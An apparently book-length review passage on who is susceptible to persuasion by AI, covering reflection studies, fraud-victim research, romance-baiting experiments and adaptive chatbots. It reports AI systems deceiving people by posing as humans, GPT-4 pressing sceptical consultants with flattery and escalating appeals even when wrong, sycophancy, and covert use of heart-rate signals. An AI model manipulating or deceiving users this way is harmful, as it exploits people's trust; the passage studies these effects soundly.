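Few experiments on persuasion by AI have measured cognitive reflection. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and recorded features such as the model, the topic and the length of the messages, but nothing about how participants think. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analyze questionnaire measures of a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to let evidence count against one's own beliefs. Wardle and colleagues argue more generally that experiments on persuasion by AI overlook people's existing habits of evaluating what they are told, and may therefore attribute the effects of these habits to the AI's arguments.

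Danry et al. (2025) tested cognitive reflection. Their 589 American participants rated how true a series of headlines were, from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Some of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw a short explanation written by the language model GPT-3, which was misleading when the verdict was wrong.

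A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Misleading explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

After the headlines, participants solved three puzzles from an extended version of the CRT. Those with higher scores were not reliably better at resisting the AI's errors. For false headlines, the estimates for verdicts alone and for verdicts with explanations had opposite signs. For true headlines, both estimates suggested some protection, at 0.16 and 0.25 points for each standard deviation in the score, but either could be due to chance. Trust in AI made a clearer difference. With verdicts alone, each standard deviation of trust increased the damage to true headlines by 0.64 points.

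Danry et al. suggest that people may defer to an AI that acts as a fact-checker, so that even those who usually check their first thought don't check the AI's claims. Three puzzles may also be too crude a measure to detect a modest benefit from reflection. The analysis was exploratory, and GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models. Participants also read a fixed text and could not question it. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that reflection strongly protects people, but it can't show whether reflection helps in a conversation.

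Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles like the bat and ball and let some of them ask ChatGPT for help. The researchers had secretly arranged for ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. For the bat and ball, the tempting answer would be 10 cents.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They chose to consult it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% versus 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In later experiments, paying people for correct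 answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right did not eliminate the effect.

A confident wrong answer can evidently stop people from solving a puzzle they might have worked out alone. But the experiment doesn't show whether reflective people are harder to mislead, because the puzzles were the task and not a separate measure of each person's thinking. The assistant was also answering a question and had no instructions to win an argument.

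A proper test would measure cognitive reflection and numeracy weeks before the conversation, using unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers would then randomly assign people to a chatbot with good arguments or one with bad arguments. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, people with high scores should be more persuaded than others by the good arguments and less persuaded by the bad ones. An experiment that used only one kind of chatbot, or averaged the results from both, could miss even a large effect of reflection.

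### Need for cognition and the StP-II

There is more evidence about need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a need-for-cognition questionnaire had 86% higher odds of answering correctly on puzzles the assistant got wrong. They also consulted the assistant less often, which may explain much of their advantage. When they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real difference. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test did reject wrong answers more often.

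Shaw and Nave at one point describe the people who relied most on the assistant as lower in "cognitive reflection", but the trait they measured was need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. Someone who enjoys thinking may avoid asking a chatbot because she wants to solve the puzzle herself. This protects her from the chatbot's mistakes even if she couldn't spot them, but it would not help if she had to use a chatbot to deal with a shop or bank.

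Jones and colleagues examined a wider range of traits in their first three experiments with an AI adviser. At the end, the student participants filled in the StP-II, a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion that Modic and colleagues published in 2018. Its ten subscales include need for cognition, attitude toward advertising, and premeditation (the habit of thinking before acting).

Within each experiment, StP-II scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When the researchers pooled all three and adjusted for differences such as how sure the students had been, each standard deviation on the scale went with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded, or about 8 points between a student one standard deviation above average and a student one below. By comparison, the adviser's proven record made a 46-point difference in the third experiment.

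Need for cognition accounted for most of the association. Each standard deviation increase was associated with a 3.9-point lower chance of persuasion. Testing ten subscales raises the risk of a false positive, and after the researchers corrected for this, only need for cognition remained significant, and only for changes in confidence. Its association with whether students ended up with the adviser's answer narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .054). Students who liked advertising or tended to act without thinking seemed slightly easier to persuade, but these differences could be due to chance.

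The students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so those who had just given up their own answers several times may have been less inclined to say that they enjoy hard thinking. All the students came from one American university, so their thinking habits probably varied less than the general public's.

Knowing the subject didn't seem to help students resist persuasion. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the initial questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who claimed to know more about probability were even slightly easier to persuade, though this result appeared in only one of the three subjects and may well be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may be less useful than a willingness to think carefully about an argument. However, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so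 the comparison was mostly between students who knew nothing about a subject and students who knew a little, and experts might have been much harder to fool.

Being sure of the right answer did protect people. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its earlier record could not distort the comparison. Among participants whose first answer was correct, the adviser's estimated success rate was 82% for those who were 50% confident and 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among those whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range of confidence. Confidence alone therefore can't explain the resistance. People who are both right and sure may have reasons they can check the adviser's claims against, whereas a reflective person who knows nothing about the subject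 has to judge the adviser's argument mostly by its coherence.

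## Past fraud victims and persuasion by AI

Fraud victims know from experience that a coherent story can be false. If people learn about persuasion from their mistakes, victims should be harder to fool next time, whether by a person or a chatbot. But they may have paid because they are easier to persuade than most people, in which case they will probably pay again. Both can be true, because the experience can make very trusting people warier and still leave them more trusting than most.

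### People who pay more than once

Most research on fraud relies on what victims remember and are willing to admit. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, used a better source, the customer records that US postal inspectors had seized from four mail fraud businesses. Two sold psychic readings, and two announced prizes that people had to pay a fee to collect. From 1999 to 2018, 1.38 million people sent the four businesses almost 11.9 million payments.

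About 62% of these people paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times made 59 payments each on average and supplied 62% of the money. They mostly sent small sums, and the sums hardly grew after the second payment, but the payments came faster. On average, 201 days passed between a person's first and second payments, compared with 20 days between payments once someone had paid more than 20 times.

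The average gap between payments would shrink even if nobody's behavior changed, because only people who pay often ever reach a twenty-first payment. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't establish that people fell further under the fraudsters' influence each time. People who have paid also receive more offers, because fraudsters sell each other "suckers lists" of their names. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) notes that the seized records show payments but not the letters people ignored. A woman who paid ten times may have answered every letter she got or one in fifty. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) that victims in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their fifties.

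Criminologists distinguish between "state dependence", where being victimized changes a person's later risk, and "risk heterogeneity", where people's risks differed from the start. In *It Happened Again*, Snyder and Golladay compared one-time and repeat victims of financial fraud and found some support for state dependence and less for risk heterogeneity. This doesn't mean that fraud makes people more gullible, because state dependence also includes being put on a "suckers list" of past victims.

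Fraud victims can also learn from a loss and still be defrauded more often than other people. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people each have a 4% chance of paying a fraudster in any year, and the other 100 each have a 40% chance. In the first year, 36 people from the low-risk group and 40 from the high-risk group pay. If nobody learns anything, about 23% of these 76 victims will pay again the next year, compared with 6% of the people who didn't pay in the first. If the loss instead halves every victim's risk, about 11% of the victims will pay again, which is still almost twice the rate among the people who didn't pay.

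### Interest in the same letter

Researchers can avoid the effect of the lists by sending everyone the same offer. Psychologists at the University of Exeter did this for the UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009). They posted 10,000 imitation prize letters, in eight versions, with a questionnaire about people's reactions. Of the 947 people who sent back usable answers, 15.5% said they had responded to a scam before. Whichever version they received, these people were more inclined to respond than the other respondents and disliked the letter less, but they still thought they were unlikely to respond.

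The number of letters the researchers sent can't explain the difference, so past victims do seem to be more open to such offers. But the researchers don't know whether the victims had always been more open to them. Fewer than one in ten people replied, and people who find prize letters interesting may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about one.

A smaller survey for the same project offers weak evidence that losing money does teach people something. It measured how prone people were to various errors of judgment, such as trusting a letter because it looked official. "Near victims", who had come close to falling for a scam, scored slightly higher than victims, although the researchers had expected them to score between victims and everyone else. The report attributes this to "once bitten, twice shy", meaning that near victims have the same weaknesses as victims but haven't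 suffered the loss that would make them careful. But the comparison included only about eleven victims and nine near victims, and most of the differences between them could be chance.

Other victims had noticed that something was wrong and paid anyway, so they didn't need a lesson in recognizing the tactic. In interviews, some described their payment as a long-odds gamble, worth a small sum in case the prize was real. Some also hid what they were doing from their families, as if they expected to be told it was foolish.

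### Targets who paid and targets who did not

To find out what protects people, researchers need to compare victims with people who faced a similar scam and kept their money. For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of these, 47% had ignored the fraudster, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money. The proportions varied greatly by type of scam. The last column of the table shows the share who lost money divided by the share who engaged.

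| Type of scam | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, among those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Job offer | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Fake check | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Prize or lottery | 59% | 15% | 25% |
| Debt collection | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

Most people who got a call from a fake tax collector hung up. A shopper who finds a fake bargain online has no unexpected call to reject, because she went looking for the product and starts dealing with the seller before anything seems wrong. Someone who asks an AI for help is in a similar position.

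Knowledge of scams appears to help. Among people who had heard of the particular scam beforehand, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Part of this gap may exist because the best-known scams are also the least convincing. DeLiema and colleagues also asked people who hadn't lost money what had protected them. Of those who ignored the fraudster, 49% mentioned knowing how scammers operate, compared with 25% of those who engaged. Fewer mentioned experience with scams (19% and 11%). The researchers couldn't ask victims this question, so the answers don't show how many victims had the same knowledge and lost money anyway.

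Knowing about the subject of a scam is different from knowing how scams work, and it may increase the risk of falling for one. The Office of Fair Trading report describes victims who knew more than average about the relevant field, such as investors who fell for investment scams and lottery players who fell for fake lotteries. In Friestad and Wright's terms, they had topic knowledge, which may have made them too sure that they could judge the offer. But this finding comes from interviews, and people who know nothing about shares may throw investment offers away, so the victims' knowledge may not have made them easier to deceive. The finding does fit the LLMimic experiment, in which people with more experience of selling and negotiating were easier to persuade.

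The link between financial knowledge and falling for fraud also seems to vary by type of scam. In the Better Business Bureau survey, people who ignored the fraudster answered an average of 3.3 of 5 finance questions correctly, and those who lost money answered 2.7. Earlier studies of investment fraud found that victims knew more about finance than other people. Both results can be right, because fewer than 2% of the people in the survey had reported an investment scam. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, which used three waves of a survey of older Americans, found no single trait that reliably predicted who would report being a victim. A questionnaire that treats fraud victims as one group may average out such differences.

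### Causes and consequences of losing money

Many of the traits that distinguish victims could be results of the fraud. In the Better Business Bureau survey, 38% of victims said they probably or certainly couldn't find $2,000 for an emergency, compared with 20% of the others. Money trouble may have made a false promise of money more tempting, or the fraud may have caused the money trouble. Victims were also somewhat lonelier. They may have had nobody to ask about a strange offer, or shame or a quarrel over lost savings may have isolated them afterward.

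The victims researchers can find are also unusual. Gallup's *Stop Scams* (2026) reports that 79% of American scam victims told at least one organization, most often a bank, but only 13% told the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. DeLiema and colleagues invited more than 90,000 people who had reported a scam, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. Those with large losses seem to have been more eager to take part.

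DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* by surveying 934 people whom postal inspectors had identified from their payments. People reported more incidents if they were lonely, liked financial risk, bought lottery tickets, or had habits that exposed them to fraud, such as answering calls from unknown numbers.

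### Telling people they have paid a fraudster

An experiment with real victims gives the clearest evidence on whether people learn from finding out they were defrauded. US postal inspectors sometimes intercept payments to fraudsters and later return them. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, write that the envelope normally comes back without an explanation, so the sender may never learn that the promised prize was fake. Researchers randomly assigned 2,253 addresses to the usual unexplained return, a letter explaining the scam and how to spot others, or the letter plus a series of mailings. Inspectors then watched for new payments from those addresses for four months.

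Of the households sent no explanation, 28.6% paid a fraudster again, compared with 26.2% of those sent one letter and 23.5% of those sent the series. The difference with one letter could easily be chance, but Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) report in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* that the five-point drop with the series was statistically significant. That drop is worthwhile for a few sheets of paper, but most of the households that would have paid still did. The last mailings arrived during the four months, so the drop may not have lasted once they stopped.

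Feedback made a much larger difference when students learned that an AI adviser had been wrong. But the students got the feedback within minutes and then dealt with the same adviser again, while the households had to apply a letter about an old payment to an offer from someone new. Three-quarters of the addresses also belonged to long-term repeat victims. Across all the groups, 29% of these repeat victims paid again, compared with 7% of the people who, as far as the inspectors knew, had paid only once before. Perhaps one loss had been enough to teach many of the one-time victims, or they had been more careful from the start.

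A victim who has learned to distrust prize letters may still trust someone who offers to get her money back. In a recovery scam, a fraudster poses as a lawyer, investigator or official and asks for an upfront fee to return the victim's money. He may know the details of the first fraud because he bought them or took part in it. The victim's knowledge that she was cheated helps him, because he agrees with her. In the Better Business Bureau survey, people who engaged with a scam and lost money were more likely than those who engaged but lost nothing to say they had seen a chance to make good on past mistakes. The survey doesn't show whether those mistakes were earlier frauds, and the seized mail records cover only prize and psychic schemes, so neither can show how often recovery scams succeed.

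A scammer who targets a past victim doesn't have to mention the earlier fraud. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, an advice page from the American bank Synovus, describes a man in Philadelphia who lost a total of a million dollars to a customer service scam and then a romance scam. Knowing how the first scam worked would have done little to protect him from the second.

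### A week of texting with an AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, December 2025) tested how an AI performs in the early part of a "romance-baiting" scam, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steers the victim toward a fake investment. Participants believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. Each texted with two partners, a person and an AI posing as a person, for at least 15 minutes a day with each over seven days. The conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

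At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = .007). They felt a stronger emotional connection to it, but they didn't rate it as clearly more reliable. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fraudster's request for an investment. 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's.

Only 22 people completed the experiment, so these percentages represent ten people who did what the AI asked and four who did what the human asked. Because the same participants received both requests, whether the gap could be chance depends on how many people did what both asked. By an exact test, the gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if all four people who did what the human asked also did what the AI asked. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity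 tool, which some people may have found more useful.

As in the comparison of AI and human advisers, the humans were amateurs. They were university employees who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their jobs. Real fraudsters have months of practice, and many work under threat in compounds run by criminal gangs. Between 70% and 80% of participants' messages went to the AI, so much of its advantage may have come from participants enjoying those chats more. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger, and people in a study may assume that nothing harmful will happen.

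The experiment therefore can't show that AI is better at fraud than a professional fraudster. It does show that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week with people who don't suspect it, and get some of them to do what it asks. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models available now.

### Warning signs that AI removes

People who have met human fraudsters often learn to look for clumsy language. Some respondents to the Better Business Bureau survey advised others to look for misspelled words. This advice was already becoming less useful before AI ran whole conversations. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 whom they asked about AI, from late 2024 onward, said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate messages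 and improve the wording. None of the interviewees described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and senior staff still handled the request for money.

A person who still relies on bad spelling to spot fraud may be worse off than someone who never learned to look for it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are fraudulent, and that 60 of these and 90 of the genuine ones contain obvious mistakes. Of the 850 messages without mistakes, 40 are fraudulent, or about 5%. If AI reduces the number of fraudulent messages with mistakes from 60 to 5, then 95 of the 905 messages without mistakes are fraudulent, or about 10%. A message without mistakes used to be half as likely to be fraudulent as the average message and is now about as likely, but someone who learned the old rule will still find it reassuring.

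Time pressure is still a useful warning sign. In the Better Business Bureau survey, people who lost money reported feeling more of it than those who engaged with a scam but lost nothing. But in romance-baiting, the pressure to invest quickly starts only after weeks of friendly conversation, when the victim already trusts the person applying it. An AI can also easily keep up a conversation for weeks before applying pressure.

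Even visible inconsistencies did little to protect participants. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. They may have taken these lapses as signs of a person, since people expect computers to remember names. Some became briefly suspicious because their new friend knew so much or was always so kind, but nearly all of them then decided that the friend was a real person.

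When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight, which makes small oddities look like obvious clues. The task was also easier by then, because participants knew that one partner was an AI and only had to choose which. Even so, they had noticed enough during the week to tell the two apart when asked.

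Identifying an AI should protect people more here than the AI-identity label did in the British policy chats, where participants already knew they were talking to a machine. A woman who discovers that her friend of three weeks is a program also learns that someone has been lying to her, which gives her a reason to doubt everything else she was told.

Software also has trouble detecting friendly scams. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on computer-generated scam conversations. One filter flagged 98% of the fake tax demands, which contained threats and urgency. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations. The test covered only the stages before anyone asks for money, when individual messages may contain nothing that a filter or a person would object to.

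Some signs are harder for a fraudster to remove, because he needs them to get paid. The Exeter psychologists found that scam letters devoted a lot of space to how to send money or get in touch. Honest companies that sell by post do this too, though less intensely. An AI can make the request sound reasonable, but the victim still has to send money or hand over information at some point. Other people can still step in then. Of the people in the Better Business Bureau survey who said that a bank, shop or other organization had tried to stop the scam, 51% lost nothing.

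Past victims may have learned to be careful at this point, or only to look for bad spelling. Gressel and colleagues don't report whether any of their participants had lost money to fraud, so their experiment can't show whether experience helped. A direct test would compare past victims with people who faced the same scams and didn't pay, and randomly assign each person a clumsy or a fluent AI that makes the same harmless request. If victims have learned only to spot signs like bad spelling, they should refuse the clumsy AI more often than the others do, but not the fluent one. If they are more persuadable in general, they should comply more often with both. Victims who now check every request with someone they trust should do well against either AI, provided the experiment gives them time to check.

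## Whether the same people stay susceptible when the persuader adapts

Age, thinking style and past losses to fraud help a little in predicting who will give in to persuasion. Much of the research behind these susceptibility profiles used the same message for everyone, such as a prize letter or a fake email. An AI can change its approach when a person resists, so it may persuade people who would have thrown the letter away. Alternatively, it may persuade the same people who would have answered the letter, plus some who nearly did.

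### Two meanings of stability

Susceptibility could be stable in two senses, and either can be true without the other. The same individuals could always be the easiest to persuade, whoever the persuader is, or the gap between two groups, such as older and younger people, could stay the same size.

Suppose a shop sends the same message to 1,000 cautious customers and 1,000 hasty ones, and the message persuades 10% of the cautious customers and 30% of the hasty ones. The shop then replaces the message with a chatbot that adapts to each customer. The table shows three possible results.

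| | Cautious customers | Hasty customers | Gap | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 20% |
| Chatbot narrows the gap | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 35% |
| Chatbot keeps the gap | 25% | 45% | 20 points | 35% |
| Chatbot reverses the gap | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 35% |

The chatbot persuades 35% of all customers in each case, so an experiment that reports only the average can't tell the three apart.

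Whether a gap has stayed the same also depends on how researchers measure it. If a chatbot goes from persuading 10% of cautious customers and 30% of hasty ones to persuading 25% and 45%, the gap stays at 20 percentage points. But hasty customers go from 3 times as likely to give in as cautious ones to 1.8 times as likely, and the ratio of their odds falls from 3.9 to 2.5. To keep the odds ratio constant, a chatbot that persuades 25% of the cautious customers would have to persuade 56% of the hasty ones. One researcher could therefore report a stable gap and another a shrinking one from the same data.

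The table also doesn't show whether the chatbot persuades the same people as the message. The message persuaded 300 hasty customers, and the chatbot that keeps the gap persuades 450. All 300 would be among the 450 if hasty customers kept the same order of susceptibility, but only about 135 (45% of 300) would be if their susceptibility to the message were unrelated to their susceptibility to the chatbot. To find out, the shop would have to try both methods on the same people.

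Mere persistence can change the gap too. Suppose the chatbot tries a new argument after every refusal, and each argument works on 10% of the cautious customers who are still refusing and 30% of the hasty ones. If p is the success rate of one argument, then after k arguments

share persuaded = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

After five arguments, the chatbot has persuaded 41% of cautious customers and 83% of hasty ones, a gap of 42 points. After twenty, it has persuaded 88% and 99.9%, a gap of 12. The gap roughly doubles between the first argument and the fifth and then shrinks, even though each argument is three times as likely to persuade a hasty customer as a cautious one, among those not yet persuaded.

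### Trait or match

Susceptibility may be a stable trait, because someone who rarely checks claims will probably fail to check them whether they come from a salesman, a letter or a chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the modest link between StP-II scores and persuasion was about equally strong in each experiment, which gives some support for a trait. But each student faced only one adviser, so the result can't show that a student whom this AI persuaded easily would also yield easily to a different persuader.

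The rival account is that susceptibility depends on the match between a person, a tactic and a moment. An investor who throws away prize letters may fall for a tip about shares, which would help explain why risk factors differ from scam to scam. The same investor may also be less careful than usual after a row at work.

Experiments on donation appeals provide some evidence for matching. In both studies reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study, where writers addressed their own demographic group. In the first study, writers had to address several groups, which is harder.

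If susceptibility is mostly a trait, a persuader who adapts should succeed more often, but mostly the same people should remain the easiest to persuade. If it depends mostly on how well the message suits the person, adapting should help most with people the fixed message didn't suit, and so change who is easiest to persuade. Both accounts are probably true to some extent, since a person can be fairly gullible in general and still be immune to flattery.

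### What personal data adds

Before they worked on the bookshop experiment, Salvi and Horta Ribeiro ran a debate study with colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). The 900 participants debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent had information on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

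When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, the odds that they would agree more with it afterward were 81% higher than for human opponents without the data. When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 22% higher, which could be chance. Giving human opponents the data had no detectable effect.

The best-known figure from this experiment is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Measuring what the data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, which gives 49% higher odds with the data (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is .07, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 3% lower odds to 128% higher.

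A much larger set of experiments found that personalization made AI slightly but reliably more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with an AI. Some versions of the AI received each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were also trained on such data, along with facts such as age and party. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points out of 100, and no single method in any study added more than one point. A typical AI moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain was about a twentieth of the total.

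These results are closer than they look. Salvi's comparison had only about 150 people on each side, and its plausible effects range down to almost no gain. The results also use different units. If 30% of people would otherwise have agreed with GPT-4, 49% higher odds would raise that to 39%, an increase of nine percentage points.

Nine points would still be far more than 0.43, and the debate format may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so the choice of argument mattered a lot. Hackenburg's models could write more, over as many as ten turns. A model that offers a dozen facts will probably include one that suits the listener, even without any information about her. Salvi's participants also had to defend a side, which tended to harden their opinions in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data.

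In both sets of experiments, the AI without personal data could still read what people wrote and respond to it. A chatbot that hasn't been told a woman votes Labour, for example, may work it out from her second message. The experiments therefore measured the value of having personal data in advance, not the value of adapting during the conversation.

The type of information used to tailor messages may also matter. Hackenburg and Margetts had found that an AI's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographics. They wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this could be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring, because they had tested one model and one way of prompting it. Matz and colleagues (2024) matched messages to psychological traits instead. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the matched messages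 more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more.

An average gain also doesn't show who was affected. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved 0.43 points further, or that a tenth of people moved 4.3 points further and the rest moved no further.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* tested a chatbot that adapted to people during the conversation, using signals they didn't know they were giving. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen to defend. In two of these, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the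 signals.

Before participants were told about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

This result may be weaker support for the match account than it looks, because the chatbot may not have matched its tone to anyone's emotions. When it didn't get the signals, it also didn't get the instructions to infer a person's state and choose a tone. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instructions, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. The signals therefore changed what it wrote, but it may still have misread people's emotions, since a racing heart can be caused by anger, interest or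 an uncomfortable headset.

The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained one, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. It may have been more persuasive simply because it asserted more, which might work on anybody. Researchers could test this by giving the model another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, tailoring replies to each person's own signals would not be the cause.

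Participants could hardly have used their persuasion knowledge against this kind of adaptation. One who had learned about the sensors still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Ana noticed the home-town remark because she could hear it, but she has nothing to recognize when the tone becomes slightly firmer after her pulse rises.

The 24 participants, aged 18 to 40, each had several conversations, which a study of stable susceptibility needs. But 24 people are too few to rank with any confidence, and each conversation was about a different topic. Someone whose opinion shifted in one conversation but not in another may just have cared less about the first topic.

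### Arguing harder with people who object

An AI can adapt in this way even if nobody has asked it to persuade. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in which GPT-4 argued harder when they challenged its analysis. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, gives more detail about 72 consultants, presumably some of the 244, who tried to check GPT-4's answers. They had to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts.

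When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other material to support it. If the consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologized, offered flattery and gave assurances of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant. It sometimes used these tactics when its answer was wrong.

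A fixed message gives trusting and sceptical readers the same arguments. GPT-4 gave one argument to a consultant who accepted its first answer and several to a consultant who objected. If the later arguments win over some sceptics, the difference in how often sceptical and trusting people are persuaded will shrink because the sceptics faced more persuasion, not because they became less sceptical.

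Chatbots can instead give way when a user objects. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which AI advice was more sycophantic than human advice, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. A chatbot that backs down at every objection would widen the gap between trusting users and those who object, because only the trusting users would end up with its original advice. A company can influence whether a chatbot gives way through its training and instructions, so adaptation may have no single effect on who is susceptible.

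The consultant study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded to consultants than of whether it persuaded them. Consultants who objected most may have received the worst answers, and GPT-4 may have justified its answers more because they asked it to. Newer models may also respond differently. To measure the effect on people, researchers would need to randomly assign consultants to a model that defends its answer or one that reconsiders it.

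### What conversation adds

Talking with an AI persuades people more than reading a message from it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, a 41% larger effect. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The conversations may have been more persuasive because the AI responded to each person, or just because it had room to say more.

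In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue for policies they had helped choose and had researched beforehand. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Even after coaching on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points.

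The researchers then made the AI's replies slower and shorter. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly. When it had to write about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half, as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations lasted as many turns as before, so it had as many chances to respond to people, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

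The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much material it presents, not from a special ability to read people. The slow AI and the coached debaters still moved people by almost ten points, and some of that may have come from adapting to people by answering their objections. How much is unknown, because the experiment didn't include a fixed message of the same length for comparison.

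The effect of making more claims is also hard to separate from the effect of matching claims to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to include one the listener finds convincing. If so, an AI can get some of the benefit of matching without knowing anything about the person.

### A larger effect or different people

Most studies of AI persuasion measure how far people move on average, but the comparison with experts also provides some evidence on who moves. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the listener. This tests the second kind of stability, because if the AI beats humans by six points among both older and younger people, the gap between the two age groups is the same with either persuader.

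For 12 of the 14 characteristics, the researchers found no reliable difference in the AI's lead. The exceptions were people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people relatively opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 among those relatively favorable, who had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. So the AI seems to have slightly widened the gap in susceptibility between people who knew less and those who knew more, and left most other gaps roughly as they were.

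This is the best available evidence that susceptibility profiles carry over from one persuader to another, but it has limits. The human persuaders also adapted to their listeners, so neither side of the comparison resembled a fixed message. A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't prove that two differences are equal. The results also describe groups, so individuals within them could have become more or less susceptible relative to one another.

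*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found no significant differences by age or gender in how far an AI shifted opinions. This is weaker evidence because it covers only one type of persuader, so it can't show whether those differences would have been larger or smaller with another.

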